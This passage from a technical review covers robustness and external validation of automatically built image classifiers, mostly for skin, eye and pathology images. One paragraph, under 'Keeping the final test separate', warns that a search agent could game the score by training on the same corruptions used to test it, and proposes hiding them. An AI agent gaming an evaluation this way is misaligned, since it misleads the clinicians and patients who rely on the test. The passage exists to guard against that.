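Selecting on clean accuracy alone gives A, the first set of weights gives B, and the second gives C. The weights express how much clean accuracy the user is willing to give up. Users rarely know this exactly, but the choice is often the same over a wide range of weights. Let w be the weight on clean accuracy, with the rest split equally among the other measures. B scores 2 points lower than A on clean accuracy and 8 points higher on each of the other measures, so it beats A when 2w < 8(1 − w), or w < 0.80. The same calculation shows that B beats C when w > 0.29.

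A minimum clean accuracy can replace the weights. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) selects the most robust model among those that meet such a minimum. With a minimum of 92%, that rule would also select B. The paper measures robustness as accuracy under noise minus clean accuracy, which would favour poor classifiers without the minimum.

A search can also reward architectures for making similar predictions on clean and noisy data. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), which concerns models of students' knowledge, uses this as one of three search objectives, alongside accuracy on clean data and accuracy on noisy data.

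Scoring damaged copies of the validation photographs takes little computation. With 1,000 validation photographs, five types of damage at three severities would add 15,000 predictions. Training on 8,000 photographs for 20 passes means processing a photograph 160,000 times, each taking roughly three times the computation of a prediction, so the extra scoring adds about 3% to the computation for training.

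The worst-clinic term takes more data away from training than the other two measures do, because the pipeline can't train on the clinics it holds out. The term is also noisy. If the worst clinic supplied 200 photographs and the other two measures used 1,000, B's score of 86.5 would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, mostly because of the small sample from the worst clinic. B's 3-point lead over A is probably real, but its 1.5-point lead over C may be due to chance.

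Adding every kind of damage to the score is unwise, because improving robustness to one kind can reduce robustness to another. In *AugRmixAT* (2022), raising the weight of one term in the training loss improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but lowered it under adversarial attack. Raising another weight improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on both corrupted and clean images.

*LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) offers some support for searching under severe conditions. Architectures selected under the worst simulated noise in optical hardware stayed competitive under milder noise, but those selected under milder noise did not always stay competitive under the worst. Hardware noise differs from blur, so a clinic would need to check this result on its own photographs.

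### Keeping the final test separate

When the score includes accuracy on corrupted images, a search will favour whatever raises that accuracy. An agent that learns that the score includes accuracy on images with Gaussian noise can add the same noise to the training images. A final test with Gaussian noise would then no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar corruption.

Even a standard augmentation recipe can have this effect. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the same vision transformer with different pretraining. The version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet, with a recipe called AugReg scored 66.5% on ImageNet-C. A version pretrained on the two billion web images of LAION-2B scored 63.0%, but did better on six of the seven other shifted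 datasets. Hwang and colleagues attribute the ImageNet-C result to AugReg's changes of brightness and contrast, which are also in ImageNet-C.

The pipeline should search on one set of corruptions and keep others for the final test. The search can use Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruption types. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy* used Gaussian noise at six strengths for the same purpose, although Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's 15 main types. If an agent runs the search, the designer can also have an outside service return only the combined score, without naming the corruptions.

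### Augmentation and pretraining

A better score helps only if the search includes robust candidates, and augmentation and pretraining are the most common ways to produce them. In the largest comparison of such methods, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to test 19 methods on six image datasets. They created three kinds of shift by controlling an irrelevant attribute, such as an object's colour or the hospital that supplied a slide. In the training data, the attribute was correlated with the label, very unevenly distributed, or missing some values.

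Ordinary augmentation and pretraining on ImageNet often gave large gains. Learned augmentation did too. It uses a generative network to redraw each image with a different value of an attribute, for example as if another hospital had stained the tissue. This method worked best against misleading correlations, but it requires training another network and knowing the attribute's value for each image. Specialized domain generalization methods rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation.

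No method was best in every setting. On images from unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, augmentation and a method that discourages domain-specific features each beat pretraining. Random colour changes lowered accuracy on those tissue images but were essential on two datasets of simple coloured objects. Ordinary augmentation also did poorly when Wiles and colleagues shrank the training set, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

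Pretrained networks have improved greatly since 2021, so the reported size of these gains is out of date, but their inconsistency still matters for automated pipelines. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can choose the best method from the dataset alone, which is a good reason to let the search try several remedies and score them on a held-out domain.

### Keeping robustness during fine-tuning

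Fine-tuning a robust pretrained network can make it less robust. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five datasets of images that differ from ImageNet's, including sketches and unusual photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ImageNet | Five shifted datasets, average |
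|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 68.3 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 81.7 | 60.3 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 |

An ordinary validation set would show fine-tuning's gain of 13 points but not its loss of almost 4 points on changed images. Training the last layer before the rest prevents that loss and is easy to add to any pipeline.

Suzuki and colleagues propose DiVE, a method for fine-tuning CLIP. CLIP turns each image and caption into a vector and classifies an image by finding the class name with the most similar vector. Fine-tuning moves these vectors and can distort their arrangement. To limit this distortion, DiVE also processes a separate collection of captioned images during fine-tuning and penalises the network unless their vectors all move by the same amount in the same direction. If vectors a and b both move by u, their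 relative position stays the same because (a + u) − (b + u) = a − b.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam, DiVE raised macro F1 from 35.0 to 37.2 on new cameras and from 48.1 to 53.1 on familiar ones. The shift gap grew from 13.1 to 15.9 points even though both scores improved, so a pipeline that minimised the gap would have rejected the better model.

The method needs a network that handles both images and text, plus a large collection of captioned images. Suzuki and colleagues used three million, and each training step processed equal numbers of captioned and target images. With only 8,000 captioned images, average accuracy on the shifted datasets was 60.6%, about the same as with the simple last-layer-first method.

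A cheaper remedy averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a) θ_before + a θ_after,

where a is between 0 and 1. This is called WiSE-FT, and it needs no further training, only a validation set for choosing a. Both networks must have the same output classes, so a skin clinic would first train a last layer for its own labels.

Hwang and colleagues tested this and other remedies by fine-tuning a network on each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet in turn and measuring how its accuracy changed on the other seven. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, but lowered it by 4.0 when the fine-tuning data were a collection of unusually difficult photographs. WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and by 0.7 after fine-tuning on the difficult photographs. Averaging the weights of four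 networks, three of them fine-tuned in different ways, raised accuracy by 3.9 points on average.

Fine-tuning can change which pretrained network is most robust. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on LAION-2B on small datasets, their robustness fell below that of networks with far less pretraining. Training only the last layer worked best for the LAION-2B networks. Robustness collapsed in networks pretrained on pairs of images and captions, but not in those pretrained on labelled images. A pipeline should therefore compare downloaded networks after fine-tuning them on the user's data, instead of relying on robustness scores published for the original networks.

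### Repairing an architecture with its own failures

Architecture search seems to offer less room for improvement. In Jung and colleagues' collection of small networks, those found by searching for accuracy on clean images came within two or three points of the best average accuracy on corrupted images. Researchers have still tried to steer the search towards robustness, usually by adapting DARTS, which puts all candidate operations into one large network.

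In DARTS, each connection computes a weighted mixture of operations such as convolution and pooling. The search alternates between fitting the network's ordinary weights on training data and adjusting the mixture weights on validation data. It then keeps the operations with the largest mixture weights and trains the resulting network again.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DARTSRepair*, added failure cases to this process. They first used DARTS to build a CIFAR-10 classifier, which scored 96.26% on clean test images and 32.58% on copies with Gaussian noise. They then picked the 1,000 misclassified noisy images that differed most from the training images, according to the network's internal features. They put half of these in the search's training data and half in its validation data, ran the search again, and retrained the new architecture on clean images alone or clean images plus the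 1,000 failures.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five runs. The last column covers the noisy images that the original network misclassified, excluding the 1,000 that the search used.

| What guided the search | Retraining data | Clean images | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Clean | 96.26 | 0 |
| 1,000 selected failures | Clean | 96.83 | 18.27 ± 2.86 |
| 1,000 random failures | Clean | 96.80 | 17.07 ± 2.24 |
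| 1,000 ordinary augmented images | Clean | 97.15 | 17.19 ± 4.82 |
| 1,000 selected failures | Clean plus the failures | 97.35 | 87.77 ± 2.08 |

The results give little support for Ren and colleagues' conclusion that failure cases can guide a search to a more robust architecture. Any advantage of failure cases over ordinary augmented images in guiding the search was within the variation between runs. The original network scores zero because the test consists of its own mistakes, and almost any other network would get some of those images right. In a preliminary experiment, a new architecture corrected 14% of the failures, but accuracy on all the noisy images rose only from 32.58% to 33.06%, so the new architecture must have misclassified nearly as many images that the original had got right.

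The large gain came from retraining on noisy images. Ren and colleagues do not report how well the original architecture performs when retrained on the same 1,000 failures, which would be the most informative comparison. If it did as well as the searched one, a user could skip the 12 hours of search and do only the retraining, which took about 32 of the 44 hours.

The retraining result is also too optimistic, because the failures used for retraining were corrupted copies of the test photographs. The researchers removed the 1,000 selected copies from the failure test, but the clean originals and copies at other severities remained. Retraining on fog failures raised clean accuracy from 96.26% to 99.32%, probably because the network had learned the labels of difficult test photographs. A clinic that wants to retrain a network on its failures should collect them from patients outside the test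 set.

### Searching for architectures that work in unseen domains

In another adaptation of DARTS, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, replaced the ordinary validation images with generated ones. Their search solves

min over α, max over G, of L(w*(α), α, G(x)),

where α describes the architecture, w*(α) are the weights fitted to the training images, G is a network that redraws image x in a new style, and L is the resulting loss. Training G raises the loss, so the generated images become harder, while the search changes α to lower it. Extra penalties stop G from changing what the image shows.

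Bai and colleagues tested the method on NICO, which contains animals and vehicles in different surroundings, such as on grass or snow.

| Method | Accuracy on NICO, % |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 75.2 |
| Random architectures from the search space | 78.7 |
| DARTS | 79.6 |
| ISTA-NAS, another ordinary architecture search | 83.6 |
| NAS-OoD | 85.2 |

Its network was about a quarter the size of ResNet-18 and beat it by 10 points. But ISTA-NAS, which used no generated images, achieved most of that gain. The generated images added at most about 1.5 points, and the published table gives no standard deviations, so it is unclear whether this exceeds the variation between runs.

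Results were better on fingerprints from an unfamiliar brand of phone, where the error averaged 1.2%, compared with 4.2% for the next best method. But the architectures did not always transfer. One found on NICO's vehicles scored 90.7% on the fingerprints, below the 93.1% of an ordinary ResNet-18, while those found on a dataset of photographs and drawings scored about 98%.

In a more recent benchmark, *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 vision transformer designs on eight shifted datasets. To avoid training each design, they took its weights from one of three large networks that contain all the designs. Within each group of 1,000 designs, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst was about 1.4 points on average for ordinary ImageNet images and about 3.8 for shifted images, with a gap of almost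 12 in one case. A search can't count on gaining that much, because it won't necessarily start from the worst design or find the best.

Finding the good designs is also difficult. Some searches save time by estimating a network's quality without training it. The best of seven such estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with accuracy on shifted images, and counting the network's parameters did slightly better, at 0.36. Among design choices, widening the internal vectors helped most consistently, while adding layers had little effect.

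Work from 2026 has mostly addressed other problems. The robust searches listed in the survey *HERCULES* (2026) mainly target adversarial attacks and faulty hardware, and take, for example, four GPU-days or 255 GPU-hours each. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) covers small networks that set the weight of each training example. The best design had three layers when wrong labels followed a fixed pattern and two when they were random. A designer with a limited budget will probably gain more by searching over pretrained networks and fine-tuning methods than over architectures.

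### Sending each image to a specialist

A pipeline can return several models instead of one. *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (Perkins, Squires and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMDIL, which uses a multimodal language model to choose among several trained classifiers for each image.

In one study, researchers combined four datasets: everyday objects and animals, satellite images, faces labelled by emotion, and medical scans labelled by organ. They trained several kinds of network on all four at once. In most versions, one dataset supplied 70% of the training images and the others 10% each. The best network for each dataset became its expert. When a new image arrives, Gemma-4-12B receives it with measurements of its blur, brightness, contrast and noise, reasons in writing, and picks one of the four domains or "unsure". The image then goes to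 that domain's expert or, if marked unsure, to the best all-round network.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the plain average of the four datasets, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Everyday | Satellite | Faces | Scans | Published overall | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 99.05 | 97.24 | 69.82 | 92.52 | 89.61 | 89.66 |
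| Majority vote of the experts | 98.87 | 98.42 | 68.35 | 96.25 | 90.47 | 90.47 |
| ARMDIL | 99.02 | 97.91 | 70.49 | 96.69 | 90.78 | 91.03 |
| Trained router | 99.13 | 98.56 | 69.81 | 97.22 | 91.18 | 91.18 |
| Perfect routing | 99.24 | 98.56 | 70.49 | 97.20 | 91.04 | 91.37 |

The published overall figures are not quite comparable. The figures for majority vote and the trained router match the plain average across datasets, while the others seem to give larger datasets more weight. This would explain why the trained router appears to beat perfect routing. Using the plain average for every method increases ARMDIL's lead over majority vote from 0.31 to 0.56 points and reduces its deficit to the trained router from 0.40 to 0.15 points.

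Gemma recognised almost all the faces but sent only 78% of the satellite images to the right expert. Accuracy on satellite images stayed near 98% because all the experts had trained on some of them. The trained router, a small ResNet-18, identified the domain correctly 99.5% of the time. For a fixed set of domains, it is therefore more accurate than a language model with 12 billion parameters and needs much less computation per image. But ARMDIL lets a user add a domain by editing the prompt, without retraining the router. The user still needs an expert that can classify the new images, and Perkins and colleagues did not test adding a domain.

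Perkins and colleagues tested routing among known domains, since all four domains were in every expert's training data. They present the system as a step towards robust classification across datasets, but the experiment provides no evidence about scans from a new hospital. Gemma might correctly classify such scans as medical and send them to an expert that fails on them. A test on a held-out scanner should measure both how often the router picks the medical expert and how often that expert is right.

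## Checking a finished model on outside data and in use

If a search selects a model by scoring candidates on data from held-out clinics, those clinics can no longer provide an independent test. External validation tests the finished classifier on data from a source that had no part in building it. Once the classifier is in use, someone also has to monitor it for drops in accuracy, usually with very few labels.

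### Freezing the model and collecting the images

Before the test, the evaluator freezes the whole pipeline: the network's weights, the cropping and resizing of each photograph, the software version and the decision threshold (the probability above which the program outputs "malignant"). If someone changes any of these after seeing the results, the test images have become development data, and the final test needs new images.

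Code-free services can make it difficult to test a finished model on outside data. Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning*, a tutorial for clinicians, that some platforms let users test only one image at a time or charge extra to export a model. A provider may also update its service, so the evaluator should export the model where possible and otherwise record the date of every run.

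How images are chosen can matter as much as where they come from. A second skin clinic could contribute photographs of every patient seen between January and March, including blurred ones, and have its doctors label the lesions without seeing the classifier's answers. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues consider a prospective trial, which collects its data after the model is finished, the strongest evidence for clinical use. They also prefer that a separate team run the external test. Developers who use public collections should report results on as many as possible, because they could easily pick the one on which the model does best.

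Results should be broken down by site and device, because a good average can hide a failure at one site or on one device. Moris and Orlando, for example, broke down their MIDOG25 results by scanner.

The evaluator should also check calibration, which is how well the classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 photographs a confidence of 80% and gets 70 of them right, it is overconfident by 10 points. The expected calibration error sorts the images into groups with similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

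ECE = sum over groups g of (n_g/n) × |accuracy(g) − confidence(g)|,

where n_g is the number of images in group g and n is the total. A classifier can have high accuracy and a high AUC but poor calibration. That is a problem for a clinic that plans to send only the uncertain cases to a specialist.

### How many images an outside test needs

For a classifier with 88% accuracy on 200 images, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/200), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, a margin of about 4.5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83.5% to 92.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. With 50 images the margin is 9 points, with 800 it is 2.3, and with 3,200 it is 1.1.

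Rare diseases require many more test photographs. If 5% of the lesions are malignant, 200 consecutive photographs will include about ten malignant ones. A classifier that catches eight of those ten has a measured sensitivity (recall on the malignant class) of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of 80% requires about 246 malignant lesions, or roughly 4,900 consecutive photographs. Collecting every malignant case from several years and a random sample of the benign ones takes less work, and sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly classified as benign) can then be estimated separately.

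These calculations assume that the images are independent, but several photographs of the same patient are not. If each patient contributes m images and the correctness of the answers has correlation r within a patient, n images carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 200 photographs of 80 patients with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 114 independent photographs, which widens the margin of error at 88% accuracy from 4.5 to 6 percentage points.

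### Code-free services on new images

Three studies compare the score a code-free service reports for its model with the model's score on new images. Choudhary, Sentil and colleagues (2023), in *Non-coding deep learning models for tomato biotic and abiotic stress classification*, photographed diseased and damaged tomato plants through a 30× lens on a phone. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Automated Machine Learning for Classifying Hemoperitoneum on Ultrasonographic Images*, looked for abdominal bleeding after injuries. Jungo and Hewer (2023), in *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, distinguished gliomas, which start in the brain, from tumours that had spread there.

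The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. For the tomatoes, this equals the published F1 score, because each image gets exactly one label and the score pools the counts over all classes.

| Task | Service | Internal score | New images | Number of new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato leaves | Google Teachable Machine | 91.7 | 76.3 | 200 |
| Tomato leaves | Google AutoML | 96.1 | 86.6 | 200 |
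| Tomato leaves | Microsoft Custom Vision | 98.2 | 88.3 | 200 |
| Abdominal bleeding | Google Teachable Machine | 97.0 | 96.5 | 200 |
| Brain tumours | Google AutoML | 98.4 | 95.1 and 96.9 (two runs) | 288 |
| Brain tumours | Microsoft Custom Vision | 96.9 | 97.9 | 288 |

The tomato classifiers lost 10 to 15 points when a different person took the pictures with a different type of phone. Sampling error can't explain this, since even the smallest drop, 9.5 points for Google AutoML, has a margin of error of about 5 points. The difference between Google AutoML and Custom Vision on the new images is only 1.7 points and could easily be due to chance. Amazon's service had the highest internal score, 99.0, but Choudhary and colleagues did not test it on the new images because the service required them to deploy the model first.

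Choudhary and colleagues say in their abstract that accuracy fell by no more than 7%, but their measure of accuracy counts true negatives, which makes the drop look small. It scores each image once for every class, so a misdiagnosed leaf still counts as correct for every class except its true one and the one predicted. With K classes and a share e of images misclassified, this accuracy is 1 − 2e/K. The published specificities imply that K was 13 for the internal images and 6 for the new ones. Teachable Machine's accuracy therefore fell only from 98.7% to 92.1%, although it misdiagnosed almost a quarter of the new leaves. Choudhary and colleagues took the small drop as a sign that the models had not overfitted, but the F1 scores do not support that.

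The ultrasound result is the most encouraging. Jeong and colleagues used Teachable Machine to train a model in about a minute on 1,800 images from three South Korean hospitals, then tested it on images of 82 patients from a fourth hospital. The model found 94 of 100 cases of bleeding and wrongly flagged one of 100 normal images. Its score was half a point lower than on the internal test, with a margin of about 3.5 points.

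However, the test conditions were favourable. The researchers kept only images that clearly showed the space between the liver and the right kidney, although ultrasound images vary greatly with the operator's skill. Half the test images showed bleeding, which helped make 99% of the alarms correct. If 5% of patients were bleeding, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 83% of alarms correct. A fairer test would include the unclear images that inexperienced doctors produce, since the tool is meant to help those doctors.

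Jungo and Hewer tested the brain tumour classifiers on cases from 28 patients left out of training. One laboratory had stained all the slides and one scanner had digitised them, so this is not an external test in the same sense. The small differences in the table show that the classifiers work on new patients at that laboratory.

In their most useful experiment, they split slides of a single tumour type by whether the case number was odd or even, which no classifier should be able to tell from the tissue. Custom Vision reported 78% precision and recall, and Google AutoML reported 80.8%. On cases left out of training, Google AutoML correctly classified 82% of the odd cases and 34% of the even ones, and Custom Vision 88% and 6%. These average 58% and 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

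The likely cause is that the services had put images of the same case in both the training and validation sets. Each case contributed up to 14 images, so a classifier could learn what each case looked like. When Jungo and Hewer divided the images of every case between the two groups, the reported score fell to about 45%. Any clinic can repeat this check with one extra training run by giving each patient one of two labels at random. If the score from that run is much higher than 50%, the service's validation score is unreliable for that dataset.

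### Retinal images

Many of the newer code-free studies involve the eye, and many of them test the model only on a held-out part of the dataset that supplied the training data. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (2026) used Google's Vertex AI on 9,540 photographs from one public dataset, with 10% kept for the final test. The average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 0.974. *Code-free automated machine learning for OCT-based classification of vitreoretinal interface diseases* (2026) treats every retinal scan as independent because the public data don't show which scans belong to the same patient. These designs can show that a service learns the task, but they don't measure its performance at a new hospital.

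Handheld cameras would be a good test of robustness, because screening programmes take them to places without a specialist or a large fixed camera. Jacoba and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Automated Machine Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Image Classification*, built code-free models to classify diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They used 17,829 handheld images of 3,566 eyes from a community screening programme. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* lists an accuracy of 97%, a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98%. These images are closer to real use than those in a curated public collection. However, there are about five images of each eye, so splitting the data by image would put pictures of the same eye in both the training and test sets.

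Some eye studies use outside data. *Automated Machine Learning for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Image Classification* trained a Google model on 2,000 wide-angle images from the Philippines and tested it on two published collections. *Development and international validation of custom engineered and code-free deep learning models* developed models for an eye disease of premature babies at a London hospital, then tested them on 338 images from four datasets in the United States, Brazil and Egypt. Using four datasets is a strength, but they average only about 85 images each. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error for one dataset would be about 7 percentage points, so even in a well-designed study it can be hard to tell at which hospital a model performs worse.

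Lack of data is rarely a good reason to skip testing on outside data, because a developer can train a model on one public collection and test it on another that labels the same disease. In *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals*, Ribeiro, Nakayama and colleagues (2024) had one ophthalmologist without coding experience build models from two public collections, Messidor-2 and BRSET.

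### A classifier that missed every case

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, trained a hand-designed network on a public collection of 4,217 retinal photographs in four classes: cataract, glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy and normal. The network found all 165 cases of diabetic retinopathy in the internal test set. That puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/165, or 1.8%, so the result looked very secure. An automated pipeline could produce the same kind of result.

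Abinash and Krishnamoorthy then assembled 3,907 outside images. In the first run, recall for diabetic retinopathy was zero, and the network gave none of the 457 diseased eyes a probability above 0.17 for the correct diagnosis. They attribute this failure to differences in colour and disease severity, since the training images showed mostly advanced cases.

In response, they corrected the colour cast of the outside images and averaged the network's predictions over six altered views of each one. Recall rose to 39.6% (95% interval 35.1% to 44.1%). They call the colour correction exploratory because they chose it after seeing the failure.

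Colour correction probably contributed little to the recovery. With the six views but no colour correction, the network classified 87.25% of the outside images correctly, compared with 87.41% after correction. If the uncorrected version had still missed all 457 diseased eyes, it would have needed to classify almost 99% of the other images correctly, while the corrected version managed 94%. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy also find that the six views gave the larger overall gain.

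The network still ranked the outside images well, with an AUC of 0.988 for diabetic retinopathy. This suggests that lowering the threshold for this diagnosis, using a few labelled local images, could fix the problem. But all the diseased eyes came from Messidor-2 and all the other outside images came from a second collection, so part of the high AUC could reflect differences between the collections instead of signs of disease. Adding healthy eyes from Messidor-2 would show whether it does.

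The perfect internal score may have a similar explanation. The training collection combines several sources and does not record each image's source, so the network could have learned to recognize images from the source that supplied most of the diabetic eyes. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of leakage.

Macro F1 fell from 0.936 in cross-validation to 0.719 on the outside data, partly because of these failures and partly because the class proportions changed. Glaucoma made up 24% of the internal test images but 7% of the outside ones. The network's F1 for glaucoma dropped from 0.885 to 0.623, but it would have dropped to about 0.81 even if the network had kept its internal sensitivity and specificity for that class.

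Calibration was poor even on the internal images. The network's average confidence was 65.1% and its accuracy was 93.8%, with an expected calibration error of 0.289. No image received a confidence above 71.6%, so a clinic that sent every case below 80% to a specialist would have sent them all. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy suggest temperature scaling, a simple remedy that divides the network's raw class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T below 1 raises the confidence. Scaling does not change which class scores highest, so the network would still have missed the same patients.

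### Agents that adapt imaging software

Language model agents can also adapt an existing model to new images without retraining it. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They gave agents three pretrained tools: Polaris, which finds fluorescent spots in microscope images, Cellpose, which outlines cells, and MedSAM, which here outlined skin lesions. The agents wrote code to alter each image before the tool processed it and to clean up the tool's output. They compared versions of this code on 25 to 100 labelled images.

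The basic agent, which used GPT-4.1, beat the tool developers' own code on all three tools. The score rose from 0.841 to 0.867 for Polaris, from 0.402 to 0.409 for Cellpose, and from 0.820 to 0.971 for MedSAM, where the maximum is 2. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues reported the highest test score among the 15 programs with the best validation scores from 20 runs. A user has no test labels, so they can't choose among those programs by test score.

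In their supplement, Wang and colleagues test how much the results depend on chance. For Cellpose, the agent beat the experts on each of four random splits of the data, but only by 0.003 on average. Using only a quarter of the 100 validation images made almost no difference.

They also compared validation and test scores for 1,200 Cellpose programs and report that only 0.7% of the programs overfitted, meaning that those programs beat the experts in validation but not on the test images. Another 2.6% beat the experts on both. Most programs never beat the experts in validation, so nobody would have chosen them. Of the 3.3% that beat the experts in validation, about one in five did not beat them on the test images.

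The success rates are more informative for a user. Of the ten best candidates from each run, 95.5% beat the experts' code on the test images for MedSAM, 80.5% for Cellpose and only 10.5% for Polaris. A user would usually have done better to keep the experts' code than to pick a leading Polaris candidate, despite the candidate's higher score in the main results. More searching could make this worse. When Wang and colleagues halved the number of trials in an added parameter search, the Polaris validation score fell from 0.733 to 0.718, but the test score rose from 0.877 to 0.910.

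The paper's "prospective validation" tests the agent on a new type of image, not on future patients. The agent adapted MedSAM to X-rays using 20 labelled images and scored 0.880 on 52 others, compared with 0.750 for the experts' code. The researchers had also predicted how three changes to the agent's design would affect the score. Two predictions were right. The third was that showing the agent the experts' code would do no harm, but it lowered the score to 0.757. Because the agent had labelled X-rays to learn from, the test is good evidence of adaptability but little evidence of robustness.

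The maintainers of one production tool have merged agent-written functions into its official code, which meant accepting responsibility for them. This is a higher standard than most agent research meets, but it does not replace measuring accuracy on the images that users now submit.

### Watching a model when labels are scarce

After a model is released, its input data can drift, meaning that their distribution changes over time, for example when a clinic replaces its lamp or a new contract brings in older patients. The classifier keeps producing answers, and the biopsy results that would reveal a problem may take weeks to arrive, if a biopsy is done at all.

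The simplest monitor compares recent inputs with a reference set. Suppose the reference photographs had an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and the last 400 photographs averaged 124. The standard error is 1, so the change is four standard errors and almost certainly real. It may still be harmless, because large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. A clinic that tests ten features every week at the 1% level will also get about five false alarms a year. An input alarm is therefore a good reason to look at some photographs, but not enough reason to retrain the model.

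Input monitoring can't detect concept shift, such as a new laboratory's stricter view of borderline growths, because the photographs themselves stay the same.

The classifier's outputs add some information. For a classifier with sensitivity s and specificity t, the share q of lesions that it calls malignant depends on the true share π:

q = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π), so π = (q − (1 − t))/(s + t − 1).

If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it should flag q = 8.75% of lesions in a clinic where 5% are malignant. If q rises to 20%, the formula gives an estimated malignant share of π = 20%. That estimate is correct if the clinic is seeing more cancer, but a bluish lamp that causes false alarms could produce the same rise in q.

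A classifier's confidence can provide a rough estimate of its accuracy. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence on recent images equals its expected accuracy on them. For Abinash and Krishnamoorthy's network, averaging confidence would have given an estimate of 65% on the internal test images, 29 points too low. A better method uses labelled images to set a confidence cutoff. If accuracy on those images is 94%, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 94% of them exceed. If 85% of later images exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

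Both versions fail when a classifier is confidently wrong. In one of Jungo and Hewer's runs, Google AutoML's average confidence on the brain images it misclassified was about 91%. If a new scanner led to more such errors, the average confidence might not fall.

A clinic should keep labelling a small random sample of its photographs. Fifty a month give a quarterly sample of 150, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at 88% accuracy. The clinic could decide in advance to investigate whenever the quarterly figure falls below 83%. If accuracy stayed at 88%, this would cause a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If accuracy fell to 80%, the clinic would detect the drop in the first full quarter about 80% of the time.

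The sample has to include lesions that the classifier labelled benign. Doctors rarely biopsy these lesions if they also consider them harmless, so biopsy results alone would omit the melanomas that the classifier missed and make its sensitivity look too high.

### Retrain, or run the search again?

When accuracy falls, the clinic should first look for a fixable cause, such as a dirty lens. If the classifier still ranks the lesions well, a new threshold may be enough, and the clinic can set it using a few hundred local labels. If the images have changed permanently, the clinic can retrain the existing design on old and new photographs together.

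Rerunning the whole search takes more computation than retraining and adds another risk of overfitting the validation set. It makes sense when retraining does not restore accuracy, when the list of diagnoses changes, or when the dataset has grown so much that a different network might now be best. A search can adapt the choice of model to changed data. In Halvari and colleagues' experiments, for example, TPOT chose a different model when the images were very noisy.

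Research on automated pipelines under drift has mostly used tabular data. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (Celik and Vanschoren, 2021) compared six strategies, including retraining the chosen pipeline and restarting the search, for several frameworks on real and artificial data streams. The best strategy depended on the kind of drift and on the framework. An agent team that rewrites its own code would add more options, and the clinic would need to compare them on its own images.

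Whatever the clinic does, its new classifier needs its own test. Before switching, the clinic can run the old and new versions on the same recent photographs. Only the photographs that exactly one version classifies correctly help show which is better. If the new version is right on 21 of 30 such photographs and the old one on 9, the difference is (21 − 9)/√30, or 2.2 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the new version is better. The comparison should also include some older photographs, because retraining on photographs from a new camera can lower accuracy on those from the old one.

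### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by its environment. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. The article does not set a minimum accuracy, require a corruption test or specify how many outside hospitals to test on.

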